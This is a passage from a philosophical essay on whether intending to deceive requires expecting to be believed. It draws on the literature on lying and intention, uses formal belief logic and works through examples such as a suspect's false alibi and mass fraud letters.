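# Must a deceiver expect to be believed? Intention to deceive and how logic can model it

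## Deceiving, intending and expecting

Deceiving someone, as philosophers traditionally define it, means intentionally causing them to believe something false. Philosophers study deception in ethics and the philosophy of language, and more recently logicians have begun to build formal models of how a lie changes what people believe. In all these fields, much depends on what "intentionally" requires, which is not obvious. In particular, must a speaker who intends to deceive also expect the hearer to end up with the false belief?

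Suppose a detective, Ben, is questioning a suspect, Anna, about a warehouse burglary. Anna was at the warehouse that evening, but she tells Ben that she was at home. She knows that a neighbour saw her drive off and that Ben has spoken to the neighbour, so she thinks there is about a one in ten chance that he will believe her. She tells the story anyway, because she has no better idea and would rather have a small chance of going home than none. Does she intend to deceive Ben?

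It seems odd to deny that she intends to deceive Ben, since she has made up a story and tells it so that he will believe it. But it also seems a little odd to say flatly that she intends to bring about something she thinks will not happen. It sounds more natural to say that she hopes to deceive him, or is trying to.

Two details distinguish Anna's case from easier ones. First, her story helps her only if Ben believes it. By contrast, in an example from Thomas Carson that James Edwin Mahon discusses in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a student denies cheating to a dean and does not care whether the dean believes it, because the dean punishes only students who confess. Second, Anna wants Ben to believe the story outright. Krstić (2021), in *Lying, Tell-Tale Signs, and Intending to Deceive*, mentions a gambler whose wife has caught him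 with his betting tickets, and who might lie merely to make her slightly less confident of what she knows. A suspect with such a modest aim could well expect to achieve it, so there would be no puzzle.

### Deception, attempted deception and lying

"Deceive" is what philosophers call a success verb, like "win" or "find". To deceive someone is to cause them to have a false belief, so deception has not happened until they have one. If Anna tries to give Ben a false belief and he believes nothing she tells him, she has attempted deception but has not deceived him.

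Lying, unlike deceiving, does not require success. To lie, on the traditional definition that Mahon sets out, is to make a statement to another person that one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it is true. If Sophie tells Nicole that she got no homework today, and Nicole doesn't believe her, Sophie has still lied. The statement need not be false either. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes this is untrue, but the comrade turns out to be there. The prisoner lied on the traditional definition, although he deceived nobody about the hiding place.

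A person can also deceive without lying. Mahon repeats an example in which John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and Mary answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she also had a date with him the night before. If John concludes that she hasn't seen Valentino, Mary has deceived him with a true sentence.

Anna is talking to another person and believes that what she says is false. Under the traditional definition, she is therefore lying if and only if she also intends Ben to believe her. It would be strange if the detective's skill meant that a guilty suspect with a made-up alibi was not lying. Some philosophers, including Carson, would say that she is lying either way, because they think lying requires no intention to deceive. But that leaves open whether she intends to deceive Ben.

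Definitions of deceiving also differ on whether it must be intentional. On the traditional definition, a person deceives only by intentionally causing a false belief that they know or believe to be false. Mahon's own definition, in *A Definition of Deceiving* (2007), also requires intention, and the victim must acquire a false belief or continue to hold one. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan's influential 1977 article "The Intent to Deceive" uses a looser definition that does not require intention. Under it, a person deceives by causing someone to acquire or keep a false belief, or to lose or miss a true one, or by allowing any of these to happen.

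In an example from Mahon, Steffi tells Paul that there is a talk on "Lewis and the Christians" on Friday. She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul comes to believe that the talk is about C. S. Lewis. On the looser definition, Steffi has deceived Paul. Many philosophers would say that she has only misled him, because they reserve "deceive" for what people do on purpose.

The choice between these definitions matters if Ben, against the odds, believes Anna. Suppose that intentionally causing a belief requires having intended it, and that intending it requires having expected it. Then on the traditional definition Anna has not deceived Ben, even though he now believes a falsehood that she told him so that he would believe it. On the looser definition she has deceived him, but not intentionally. Neither description seems right, and both depend on the assumption that intending requires expecting.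 This is limited evidence against that assumption, since how we use "intentionally" after a lucky success may not be a reliable guide to what a person intended beforehand.

### Augustine on the wish to deceive

The intention to deceive is central to the subject largely because of Augustine of Hippo. In *On Lying*, written around 395, he located the liar's fault in "the desire of deceiving in the uttering of his mind". For him, the speaker is at fault whether or not the hearer believes the falsehood, and even if the statement happens to be true, provided that the speaker thought it false and wanted to deceive.

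This doesn't settle whether Anna intends to deceive, though it seems to support the view that she does. Augustine is listing the possible outcomes once the liar has spoken. A liar who was confident of being believed but wasn't fits the passage just as well as Anna does.

Augustine comes closer to her case with two speakers who expect to be disbelieved. One man knows that robbers are waiting on a road and fears for a traveller who distrusts him. He tells the traveller that there are no robbers, so that the traveller will think there are some and stay away. Another man truthfully tells someone who distrusts him that there are robbers on the road, so that the hearer will think it safe and walk into them. Augustine asks which of the two lies, and works through the possible definitions. If lying is willingly saying something false, the first man lies. If it is speaking with the will to deceive,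 the second does. If either is enough, both lie, and if a lie must be a falsehood told in order to deceive, neither does. Augustine leaves the choice open, and is certain only that a falsehood told to deceive is a lie.

Although there is doubt about which of the two men lies, it is clear which one intends to deceive. The man who sends the traveller to the robbers does, and the man who saves him does not. Each man takes the traveller's distrust into account and chooses the sentence that will produce the belief he wants. Since both expect to produce the belief they aim at, their cases cannot show what happens to intention when a speaker aims at a belief he does not expect to produce. Anna's case can. Her hearer also distrusts her, but she has no sentence that would turn his distrust to her advantage, and she says the one that would work if he trusted her.

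### How strong an expectation

"Expect" can mean that the speaker is sure the hearer will come to hold the false belief, thinks it likely, or merely thinks it possible. Anna only thinks it possible.

The expectation condition requires a deceiver to believe that the hearer will come to hold the false belief. Its plausibility depends a good deal on how strong this expectation must be. If the deceiver has to be sure, the condition rules out both Anna and a practised fraudster who thinks that nine victims in ten will fall for the story, yet it is hard to believe that the fraudster doesn't intend to deceive the tenth. The real disagreement is over a weaker reading, on which the deceiver has to think success likely, so that the fraudster meets the condition and Anna does not. If the deceiver only has to think success possible, Anna meets it too and the condition excludes only speakers who think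 success impossible, but "expect" then loses most of its ordinary meaning.

Krstić imagines a speaker, Artie, who is sure he will not be believed. Artie knows that a man called Tony committed a murder in Artie's bar, but he is afraid to testify. He believes that he blushes always and only when he lies, and that the police know this. He tells them that Tony definitely did not do it, counting on the blush to give him away. Krstić notes that Artie neither intends to mislead the police nor expects to. Because he lacks both the aim and the expectation, his case cannot show which of the two an intention to deceive depends on. Anna's case is a better test, because she wants the police to believe something false but does not expect them to.

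Three questions come out of this, two about intention itself and one about logic.

- **Is expecting the false belief necessary for intending it?** Mahon quotes from the philosopher Don Fallis the principle that one cannot intend to do something that one does not expect to succeed at. If this is right, Anna does not intend to deceive Ben, however hard she is trying.
- **Is expecting the false belief sufficient for intending it?** Change the story so that Anna really was at home. She says so, truthfully, and is sure that Ben will take it for a lie and conclude that she was at the warehouse. She expects her words to leave him with a false belief, but she does not say them in order to bring that about. Her aim, meaning what she acts in order to bring about, is that Ben should believe the truth. His false belief is a side effect, a result that she foresees and does not act to produce.
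- **What must a formal language contain to express the intention?** Perhaps a logician can define the intention to deceive in terms of what speakers believe, or prefer, or choose. Or perhaps the language needs a separate symbol for intending, with rules of its own.

### Situations, beliefs and announcements

Logicians usually describe belief using possible situations, which are ways things might be. Let *a* stand for Anna, *b* for Ben, *p* for the sentence "Anna was at home that evening", and ¬*p* for its negation. Two situations are enough to begin with in the original story, one where *p* is true and the actual one, where *p* is false. For each person, the model specifies which situations are compatible with what that person believes.

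The formula B_a p means "Anna believes that *p*". It is true if *p* holds in every situation compatible with Anna's beliefs. Before she speaks, only the actual situation is compatible with her beliefs, so B_a ¬p is true. Ben may lean towards thinking her guilty, but he has not made up his mind. Both situations are compatible with his beliefs, so neither B_b p nor B_b ¬p is true. Belief in this sense can be mistaken, because the usual rules require only that a person's beliefs be consistent and that people be right about what they believe.

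Belief operators can also be nested. B_a B_b p means "Anna believes that Ben believes that *p*", and it is true if Ben believes *p* in every situation compatible with Anna's beliefs. Nested formulas matter because a lie can work at one level of belief and fail at another. Van Ditmarsch, Hendriks and Verbrugge (2020), in *Editors' Review and Introduction*, give the example of Alice, who lies to Carol that Bob is a spy. Carol knows that he isn't and doesn't change her mind, but she comes to believe, falsely, that Alice thinks he is.

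The remaining idea is that an announcement changes beliefs. A lie is then a step from a model of what everyone believes beforehand to a model of what they believe afterwards. Van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues, in *On the Logic of Lying* (2012), work through a courtroom alibi of this kind, where everyone assumes that the witness knows the true answer. The standard way to model a truthful announcement is to delete every situation in which the statement is false. Applied to a lie, this deletes the actual situation, so the model no longer describes the world. They therefore keep the actual situation and change what the hearers take to be possible. In Anna's case, if Ben accepts her story, the situation where she was at home becomes the only one compatible with his beliefs. Now B_b p is true, and so is B_b B_a p, since Ben thinks that Anna is telling him what she believes. Anna still believes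 ¬p, so the deceit has succeeded.

In this second model, however, the actual situation is still the only one compatible with Anna's beliefs, and in it Ben believes *p*. B_a B_b p is therefore true, which means that Anna is sure her lie has worked. The model fits a confident liar, but not Anna. To describe her, it needs at least one more situation, in which she was not at home and has told the same story, but Ben has not believed it. If her beliefs are compatible with both this situation and the actual one, she is not sure whether the lie has worked.

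The notation can therefore express two of the three strengths of expectation. Anna is sure of success if she believes that B_b p will be true after her announcement. She thinks success is possible if she does not believe that B_b p will be false after it. The language has no formula for "likely", because it can represent whether a situation is compatible with her beliefs but not that she gives it nine chances in ten. Expressing this middle reading of the expectation condition requires adding something to the language, such as probabilities.

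A speaker's aim is harder to express in logic than her expectation. A second suspect might give Ben the same false alibi as Anna and share her beliefs about that evening and about how Ben will take the story, but want only to have something on the record and not care whether Ben believes it. Formulas about those beliefs have the same truth values for both suspects, although only Anna is trying to make Ben believe her. Van Ditmarsch, Hendriks and Verbrugge call the intentional side of lying "important but difficult to capture". In the 2012 paper, van Ditmarsch and colleagues include the intent to be believed in their definition of lying but leave it out of the main model to keep the logic simple. They add that a logician could represent this intent with a preference relation for each agent, independent of belief, since people can believe things they do not prefer and vice versa. Sakama, Caminada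 and Herzig (2014) instead include intention in the logical language, alongside belief and communication.

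## The case that a deceiver must expect to succeed

Philosophers who think that a deceiver must expect to succeed mostly argue from a general claim about intention rather than from examples of deception. They claim that anyone who intends to do something believes that they will do it. If this is true of going to a concert, it should also be true of deceiving a detective. Anna thinks there is only about a one in ten chance that Ben will believe her false alibi, so on this view she does not intend to deceive him.

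### "I intend to go, but I may not be there"

The best-known argument for the general claim comes from Paul Grice's 1971 article "Intention and Uncertainty". Levy (2018), in *Why Cognitivism?*, quotes Grice's imagined conversation. A man says that he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday. His friend says that he will enjoy it, and the man replies that he may not be there. When the friend doesn't understand, the man explains that the police are going to ask him some awkward questions that afternoon and that he may be in prison by the evening. The friend complains that he should have said so to begin with. He could have said that he intended to go if he was not in prison, that he would probably be going, or that he aimed to go.

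The complaint seems fair. Grice concludes that saying without qualification that someone intends to do something suggests that he "does not think it doubtful" that he will do it. Hoping is different, since "I hope to go, but I may be in prison" is an ordinary remark. In 1976, Gilbert Harman treated belief as the mark that distinguishes intending from hoping, wishing and wanting. This would explain why it sounds natural to say that Anna hopes to deceive Ben. But action could also separate the two attitudes, since a person can hope for rain without doing anything about it, whereas Anna has made up a story and is telling it.

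Taken at face value, Grice's conversation supports a very strong condition. The friend offers "I should probably be going" as something to say instead of "I intend to go", so thinking success likely is apparently not enough to count as intending. By that standard, even the practised fraudster does not intend to deceive the next victim. *Uncertainty and Intention* (2023) challenges this standard with the sentence "I will probably go to the store". Someone who says this has not quite predicted that they will go, yet they seem to be telling us their plans. The paper concludes that intending cannot imply both believing that one will act and being committed to acting.

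Levy doubts that the oddness of the conversation reveals anything about intention itself, and explains it with Grice's own idea of conversational implicature, which is something a speaker conveys that does not follow from the words. The usual test for an implicature is whether the speaker can cancel it. In Levy's example, someone can say without any oddness that they intend to scale a mountain but suspect they might not make it, because it is going to be very hard. If so, the concertgoer was at fault for withholding an important fact, not for contradicting himself.

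Levy also compares these remarks with Moore's paradox, the absurdity of "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". That sentence is as absurd to think as it is to say. If intending to do something included believing that one will do it, it should be similarly absurd to *decide* to do something while not believing that one will. But people seem able to do this. Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who is as certain as he can be that he will break down under torture, and who is determined not to. Levy does not think that such cases refute the general claim, since its defenders can describe them differently, but they do make the linguistic evidence much weaker.

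The evidence is no clearer for deception. "I'm going to tell him I was at home, but I doubt he'll fall for it" sounds fine. "I'm going to deceive him, but I doubt he'll fall for it" sounds contradictory, because the speaker predicts success and then doubts it. "I intend to deceive him, but I doubt he'll fall for it" is somewhere in between, and how it sounds is weak evidence either way.

### Intending and predicting

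Other arguments concern the state of mind of a person who intends something. In *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, Clark imagines someone who is about to open a door when another person asks why they are going to let the cat out. If they had no idea that there was a cat, they may have been about to let it out, but they did not intend to. Clark uses examples like this to support the view that intending to do something entails believing that one will do it. But the example directly shows only that people cannot intend things they have no idea they will do. Anna is well aware that she might deceive Ben, even though she doesn't think that she will.

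Clark's account of deciding gives the expectation condition stronger support. On this account, a person who decides to do something answers the question of what they will do, and if they then don't do it, they were wrong about something. Anna has answered the question of what she will say to Ben, but not whether he will believe it, so if he doesn't, she will not have been wrong about anything. By this test, she intends to tell Ben the story but does not intend to deceive him.

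David Velleman goes further and holds that an intention is itself a kind of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) quotes his description of intentions as "self-fulfilling expectations" that are motivated by a desire for their fulfilment. Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Intending is Believing*, likewise identify intending to do something with believing, on the basis of one's practical reasoning, that one will do it. A person normally needs evidence before forming a belief about the future, but Velleman thinks intentions are an exception because they supply their own evidence once formed. If I decide to take a walk, I know that I have decided to and that I tend to do what I decide, so I have good reason to think I will take one. Grice thought that this would make deciding a case of "licensed wishful thinking". On his own view, people infer what they are going to do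 from what they will themselves to do and what they know of their abilities.

Self-fulfilling expectations are hard to apply to deception. Anna's decision to tell the story makes it nearly certain that she will tell it, but has much less influence on whether Ben will believe it. To expect him to believe her, she would need evidence about Ben, such as how trusting he is and what the neighbour told him, and the evidence she has is discouraging. If she talked herself into expecting success anyway, that really would be wishful thinking. It follows that two suspects could tell the same story for the same purpose, but only the one with the more gullible detective would intend to deceive. Harman and Velleman could accept this. A good archer and a beginner may both shoot at the same distant target, and it is not absurd to say that only the good archer intends to hit it.

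Both philosophers say that in doubtful cases, such as the beginner's or Anna's, a person intends only to *try*. This fits Anna, since she is trying to deceive Ben and fully expects to try. Critics such as David Pears and Hugh McCann ask whether someone who tries and fails has really done what they intended. If Anna intended only to try, then everything has gone as she intended even if Ben laughs at her story, and she would not see it that way.

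Another way to save the general claim is to weaken it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intention, Kieran Setiya suggests that forming an intention may do no more than make a person more confident of acting than they would otherwise be. Anna meets this condition. If she said nothing about where she was, Ben would have little reason to think that she was at home, and once she decides to tell her story, she gives it one chance in ten of working. But she meets the condition while still thinking that she will probably fail, so it is no longer the expectation condition.

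### Planning on success

Michael Bratman's 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* explains intentions by what people use them for. Nobody can work out everything at the moment of acting, so people settle some things in advance and plan around them. Someone who has decided to go to Chicago on Tuesday can book a hotel, arrange to meet a friend there and turn down a dinner at home. Planning this way works best when a person's intentions are consistent with one another and with the person's beliefs, and when the person goes on to intend the steps the plan needs.

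Velleman uses this to argue that intending requires believing. He asks why anyone should plan on his being in Chicago on Tuesday if he himself is agnostic about whether he will be there.

The argument applies easily to Anna. Suppose her sister offers to collect her from the police station at six. If Anna intended to deceive Ben in the way that people intend to go to Chicago, she could treat her release as settled and accept the lift. In fact she would do better to warn her sister that she may be there all night, and to find a lawyer. A confident fraudster, by contrast, may book a flight before the victim has signed anything. This is probably the best argument for the expectation condition, because it is based on the role of intentions in planning and not on which sentences sound odd. It supports the middle strength of expectation, since the fraudster must think success likely to book the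 flight but need not be sure of it.

Levy has two answers to Velleman. First, other people can plan on Velleman being in Chicago because he has *told* them he is going, which gives them a reason whether or not intending involves believing. Second, Velleman can make tentative plans as long as he thinks there is a reasonable chance he will be there. Anna could likewise make a tentative plan by telling her sister to keep her phone on.

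When people intend a result, their planning also includes looking for ways to bring it about, as well as relying on it. Anna wants Ben to think she was at home, so she has worked out what she will say she was watching on television, and she takes care not to mention the car. In this respect she behaves exactly like someone who intends to deceive, although she does not count on having deceived him. The planning argument against her having that intention therefore succeeds only if counting on a result is essential to intending it.

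Bratman does not think so. He describes a cyclist who intends to stop at a bookstore on her way home. She is forgetful and knows she is likely to ride straight past it, so she intends to stop without believing that she will. (Donald Davidson's man making carbon copies, who doubts that his writing is going through all ten sheets, raises a similar problem for the belief requirement.) Saying that the cyclist intends only to try does not help much. Richard Holton points out that nothing would keep her from the bookstore if she tried to stop there. If she forgets about it, she will not even try, so her doubts about stopping are also doubts about trying. Anna's case is less damaging to Harman and Velleman, because she is sure that she will try to deceive Ben and doubts only that she will succeed.

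Bratman's own requirement is weaker than theirs. A person may intend to do something without believing they will succeed, but may not rationally intend it while believing they will fail. Because this is a requirement of rationality rather than part of the definition of intention, someone who violates it could still have the intention and be irrational.

Whether Anna believes that she will fail depends on how much confidence belief requires. In the sense of B_a she does not believe it, because her beliefs leave success open. She therefore meets Bratman's requirement, which on this reading supports only the weakest expectation, that success is possible. If nine chances in ten are enough for belief, however, she believes that she will fail, and an intention to deceive Ben would be irrational. Yet what she is doing does not seem irrational.

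Bratman can describe such people without calling them irrational. He notes that it can make sense to attempt two things in the hope of achieving one, even when you know that you can't do both. A fraudster might write to two business partners, telling one that their supplier has gone bankrupt and the other that the supplier has doubled its prices. He knows that the partners will talk and settle on one story at most, but either story would serve his purpose. If he intended each partner to believe what he wrote, his intentions would be inconsistent with his beliefs, and there is no reason to credit him with only one of them. Bratman would say that the fraudster intends to try each deception but does not intend either partner to be deceived. A "guiding desire" for each result steers what he does, which Bratman calls *endeavouring*.

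This matters for the definition of lying, which on the traditional view is making a statement "with the intention" that the hearer believe it. Bratman thinks this phrase sometimes refers to a full intention and sometimes only to a guiding desire. If a guiding desire is enough, Anna is lying even if Bratman is right that endeavouring is not intending. McCann objects that Bratman posits extra states that resemble intention and gives an ordinary phrase two meanings to keep his consistency requirement. One could instead say that the fraudster intends each deception and that the consistency requirement has exceptions.

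### Expectation in definitions of lying

Chisholm and Feehan's "The Intent to Deceive" builds an expectation into the definition of lying. It defines a lie as an assertion of something the speaker believes to be false or not true. To assert something, the speaker must believe that the circumstances justify the hearer in believing both that the speaker accepts what he is saying and that he intends to help bring the hearer to think he accepts it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mahon quotes Fallis's gloss on this definition, that you are lying only if "you expect that you will be successful in deceiving someone about what you believe".

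The gloss goes further than the definition. You can think that a hearer would be *justified* in trusting you without thinking that the hearer will. A fraudster with flawless forged papers may think that a stubborn customer has every reason to trust him, and still expect the customer to walk away. Even with the gloss, the expectation is about the hearer's view of the speaker's beliefs, which in the notation for Anna and Ben is B_b B_a p, not B_b p. On Fallis's reading, the definition supports at least the middle strength, that the speaker thinks this particular deception is likely to succeed.

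The definition also excludes some statements that seem to be lies. Ben has spoken to the neighbour, so Anna presumably does not think that he would be justified in trusting her. On this definition, she therefore asserts nothing and does not lie. Chisholm and Feehan accept a similar result for an example of Kant's, in which a thief takes a man by the throat and asks where his money is, and the man says that he has none. Carson objects that on their definition a notoriously dishonest person cannot lie to people who he knows distrust him, a result Carson calls "very odd and unacceptable". Alan Strudler argues that the thief may find his victim credible because fear gives the victim a motive to tell the truth, but that would not make the notorious liar credible.

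Even if the definition is right, it sets a condition on lying, not on intending to deceive. Chisholm and Feehan hold that the man in Augustine's example who sends the traveller to the robbers intends to deceive but does not lie. So in their view, someone can intend to deceive without meeting their conditions for assertion.

Simpson (1992), in *Lying, Liars and Language*, requires less of a liar. On his account, a liar invites the hearer's trust, intending to mislead the hearer about what the liar believes and thereby about the matter itself. The liar must invite this trust but need not gain it. If Ben recognises that Anna is presenting herself as sincere but doesn't believe that she is, she has still lied to him.

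Simpson does set a limit where trust is impossible. In war, he thinks, I may hope to feed my enemies false information, but I "cannot hope to deceive them regarding my statement". He allows that people call such statements lies, but regards this as a different use of the word, and suggests that some courtroom statements may be similar. This limit supports only the weakest expectation, and Anna meets it, because Ben is suspicious but listening, and she thinks he might come round. Simpson's limit also excludes *hoping* to deceive, so it differs from Harman's distinction between hoping and intending.

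### Bald-faced lies

The claim that intending requires expecting also plays a part in the dispute over bald-faced lies, which are false statements that the speaker does not expect anyone to believe. Suppose that a student denies cheating to a dean, and that the student knows the dean has proof. One can then argue as follows:

1. The student does not expect the dean to believe him.
2. Nobody can intend something that they do not expect to achieve, so he does not intend to deceive the dean.
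3. He is lying.
4. Therefore, lying does not require an intention to deceive.

Carson and Roy Sorensen both accept the conclusion. But in Carson's version of the story, the conclusion hardly depends on the claim about expectation. His student needs only to avoid confessing, and may even enjoy thinking that the dean knows he is guilty. Such a student doesn't want the dean to believe him. To test whether expectation matters, we could change the story so that the student is ashamed and badly wants the dean to think well of him, but still knows about the proof. He expects to fail as much as Carson's student does. If the ashamed student seems to intend to deceive and Carson's student doesn't, the difference is that Carson's student doesn't aim to be believed, and we don't need the claim about expectation to explain it. Jörg Meibauer rejects the conclusion even for Carson's student, who he thinks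 does intend to deceive.

The claim about expectation can also be used against Carson, to deny that the student is lying. Carson thinks that a liar warrants a statement, which means promising or guaranteeing that it is true, and one of his definitions requires the speaker to *intend* to do this. He discusses two hardened negotiators who routinely misstate their limits and know this about each other, and he says that they do not warrant what they tell each other. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mahon adds that if nobody can intend what they do not expect to achieve, such a negotiator cannot even intend to warrant the statement "That is the highest I can go". The same seems to hold for a student who believes that the dean already knows he is guilty. If so, the claim about expectation implies that he is not lying, as well as that he does not intend to deceive, and the argument loses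 its counterexample.

Carson could reply that a guarantee does not depend on anyone accepting it, since a shop can guarantee a watch to a customer who thinks the guarantee is worthless. Other definitions avoid the difficulty more easily. Andreas Stokke holds that a liar proposes that everyone accept a falsehood for the sake of the conversation, and a person can propose something while expecting it to be rejected. For Sorensen, lying is asserting what one does not believe, and an assertion need only be plausible enough that someone with no other information might believe it. Critics doubt whether statements that everyone present knows to be false are assertions, which makes it less certain that the student is lying.

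Jennifer Lackey grants that the student may not intend the dean to believe him, but argues that he still has a deceptive intention. On her account, a liar must intend to be *deceptive*, and concealing information is a way of being deceptive even if nobody acquires a false belief. The student withholds the confession that the dean needs in order to punish him. He fully expects to succeed in this, so he counts as intending it even if intention requires expecting success. Fallis replied in 2015 that bald-faced lies are not intentionally deceptive. It is unclear what the student conceals, since the dean already has proof and a confession would tell him nothing new about who cheated. If Lackey is right, she has tied lying to something broader than deception in the traditional sense, which requires causing a false belief rather than just keeping someone ignorant.

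Whether or not these replies succeed, bald-faced lies are poor evidence that Anna does not intend to deceive. The student in the argument is sure he will not deceive the dean, because he knows the dean has proof. Sorensen's examples are similar. In one, a doctor in an Iraqi hospital tells a journalist "I see no uniforms" while the journalist can see patients in uniform. We can conclude that these speakers do not intend to deceive by assuming only that nobody can intend what they are sure will not happen. This assumption is much weaker than the principle in the second step, and it does not rule out Anna's intention, because she is not sure that she will fail. A philosopher can therefore agree with Carson and Sorensen that lying requires no intention to deceive, and still hold that Anna intends to deceive.

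## The case that aiming at the false belief is enough

Anna thinks she will probably fail, though she is not sure. On the opposing view, she still intends to deceive Ben, whatever she thinks her chances are, because it is enough that she tells the story in order to make him believe something false.

The best-known support for this view comes from Donald Davidson. In his example, a man presses hard as he writes because he wants to make ten legible carbon copies, but he neither knows nor is confident that he is succeeding. Davidson says that if the man is in fact making ten legible copies, he is "certainly doing it intentionally" (quoted in Stathopoulos, *Knowing Achievements*). Davidson reaches the same verdict about a man who writes a will to provide for his children and doubts until his death whether it will work. This case is closer to deception, because the result depends on what other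 people do.

### From carbon copies to lies

The argument carries over to Anna as follows:

1. The man presses hard in order to make ten copies, and Anna tells her story in order to make Ben believe that she was at home.
2. He is not confident that he will get ten copies, and she is not confident that Ben will believe her.
3. If ten copies come out, the man has made them intentionally. In the same way, if Ben believes Anna, she has deceived him intentionally.
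4. People intend to do what they do intentionally. Anna therefore intended to deceive Ben, and since she had the intention before she knew the outcome, she would have had it even if he had laughed at her.

Davidson's man merely lacks confidence that he will succeed, whereas Anna thinks she will probably fail. We can make the cases match by supposing he thinks each copy has an 80% chance of being legible, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are legible is then 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so he should expect to end up with fewer than ten. But if all ten turn out to be legible, it would be strange to say that he had not made all ten on purpose.

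The fourth step, which philosophers call the "simple view", is the most controversial. Bratman rejects it and would say that the man only endeavours to make ten copies. But someone can reject the fourth step and still accept the third, which is enough for the traditional definition of *deceiving* because that definition requires only that the deceiver cause the false belief intentionally. So someone who accepts Davidson's verdict can agree with Bratman about intention and still conclude that a person can deceive without expecting to. The fourth step matters for lying and attempted deception, because these may fail to produce a false belief, and then the person has not intentionally caused one.

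Stathopoulos doubts that Davidson's verdict is as certain as it sounds. He defends Anscombe's claim that anyone doing something intentionally knows they are doing it. He suggests that if it is uncertain whether ten copies will come out, we could compare the man to a lottery winner, and nobody would say that someone wins the lottery intentionally.

However, the lottery player has no control over the draw, and that, rather than the long odds, is why they can't win intentionally. Someone who bets on heads has an even chance, but they don't win intentionally either, because nothing they do affects how the coin lands. A basketball player who scores from the halfway line one time in ten does score intentionally when the ball goes in, because the way they throw it helps to explain why it goes in. Davidson's man can likewise affect his result by pressing hard, and Anna can affect hers by choosing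 her details and leaving out the car. Her success is intentional, like the basketball player's, if Ben believes her because the story hangs together, but it is luck if he believes her only because he has mixed up two witness statements.

The lottery does show that the opposing view needs a small addition. A lottery player buys a ticket in order to win, but we would normally say he hopes to win, not that he intends to. Aiming at a result is therefore enough for intending it only if the person also thinks that how they act can affect whether it happens. This requirement sets no minimum for the chance of success.

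Stathopoulos also replies more generally that perhaps nobody intentionally wins a race, outlives an enemy or gets to the moon. He calls these achievements, because nobody is doing any of them unless they will eventually have done it. A runner intentionally takes part in a race and may end up having won it. "Deceive" is a verb of the same kind, so we could say that Anna intentionally tells Ben a story and may end up having deceived him.

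This describes Anna well, but it applies equally to a fraudster who is sure he will be believed. If nobody can achieve anything intentionally, nobody deceives intentionally, and on the traditional definition nobody deceives at all. Stathopoulos's alternative is to say that people who intentionally achieve something do have a true belief that they will succeed. That brings back the expectation condition, but it requires denying that the man who finds ten good copies made them intentionally.

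### A lie that will probably fail

It can be perfectly reasonable to tell a lie that will probably fail. Suppose that a traveller without a ticket tells an inspector that someone has stolen it, and that the inspector will let him off only if he believes this. The numbers here are invented. The lie has a 5% chance of success, success is worth 100 to the traveller, and telling the lie costs him 2 in embarrassment. His expected gain is

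0.05 × 100 − 2 = 3,

so he does better, on average, by lying than by saying nothing. With these stakes, lying pays whenever the chance of success is above 2%.

On the expectation condition, the traveller would intend to deceive only if his inspector were more trusting, just as a suspect's intention would depend on how gullible the detective is. The result is even odder when a speaker's chances change mid-conversation. Suppose the traveller puts his chances at 5% when the inspector looks bored, 60% when the inspector nods, and 20% when the inspector asks to see his bag. If an intention to deceive requires thinking success more likely than not, the traveller acquires the intention at the nod and loses it when asked about the bag, although he has been trying to do the same thing throughout. It seems more accurate to say that he intended to deceive the inspector all along and that his hopes rose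 and fell.

Velleman could answer that when the inspector nods, the traveller can start to count on getting home without a fine. But the traveller would hardly call that a change in what he intends.

The calculation shows that a rational person can act in order to deceive while expecting to fail. It doesn't show that "intending" is the right word for this, and Harman would still say that the traveller intends only to try.

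### A million letters

Mass fraud creates a different problem for the expectation condition. Suppose a fraudster sends the same false story to a million people and expects one in ten thousand to believe it. He expects to deceive about a hundred people, but he thinks there is only a 0.01% chance that any particular recipient, say a retired teacher called Ruth, will believe him. If Ruth does believe him and sends him her savings, it would be absurd for him to argue in court that, because he never expected her to fall for it, he did not deceive her intentionally.

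The natural reply is that his expectation attaches to the whole scheme. He is practically certain that *someone* will believe the story, so he meets the expectation condition for deceiving someone. Let *f* stand for the fraudster, number the recipients from 1 to *n*, and treat near certainty as belief. Then

B_f (B_1 p ∨ B_2 p ∨ … ∨ B_n p)

is true, which means that he believes that at least one recipient will believe the story. But B_f B_1 p is false, and so is the corresponding formula for every other recipient.

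This reply explains how the fraudster can plan to rent a flat by counting on a hundred victims together, even though he can't count on Ruth alone. It has more trouble explaining his intention towards Ruth. If he intended only that someone should believe him, it seems he never intended to deceive her, yet he wrote to her for exactly that purpose. Her false belief is not a side effect of the scheme, because the scheme consists of letters like hers. A defender could say that the fraudster deceived Ruth intentionally because deceiving her was part of how he carried out his intention to deceive someone. But then he intentionally deceived a particular person whom he did not expect to deceive, so the expectation condition no longer holds for individual victims.

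The reply also makes the fraudster's intentions depend on the size of his mailing list. With 10,000 letters, the chance that at least one person believes him is about 63%. With 1,000 letters it is about 10%, and it passes one half at roughly 6,900. On the middle reading of the expectation condition, a fraudster who sends 8,000 letters therefore intends to deceive someone, but one who sends 6,000 does not. If he sends only one letter, there is no larger scheme that he could expect to succeed. Anna and the traveller are in that position, so either they lack an intention that the fraudster has, although they too say something false in order to be believed, or his intention never depended on the size of the scheme.

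The opposing view also has a problem here. If the fraudster intends to deceive each recipient, he has a million intentions and is sure that he will not carry out most of them. Bratman wanted to avoid this conflict between intention and belief in cases where someone attempts two incompatible things. A defender of the opposing view has to say that intentions of this kind, unlike plans, need not be consistent with one another and with a person's beliefs. That is plausible for the fraudster, since his letters don't interfere with one another and he loses nothing if most of them fail.

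### Belief, confidence and knowledge

So far, the result aimed at has been full belief. But some speakers who expect disbelief may, like the gambler with the betting tickets, aim for something less and fully expect to get it.

In *What is Lying?*, Fallis (2009) is more tentative than the principle Mahon quotes from him suggests. He writes only that it is "not clear" that a person can intend what they do not expect to achieve. He also imagines telling a woman at a fancy party in Washington that he is the Prince of Denmark. He may not expect her simply to believe him, but he thinks he can still intend to deceive her, since he may hope at least to make her more confident of something false.

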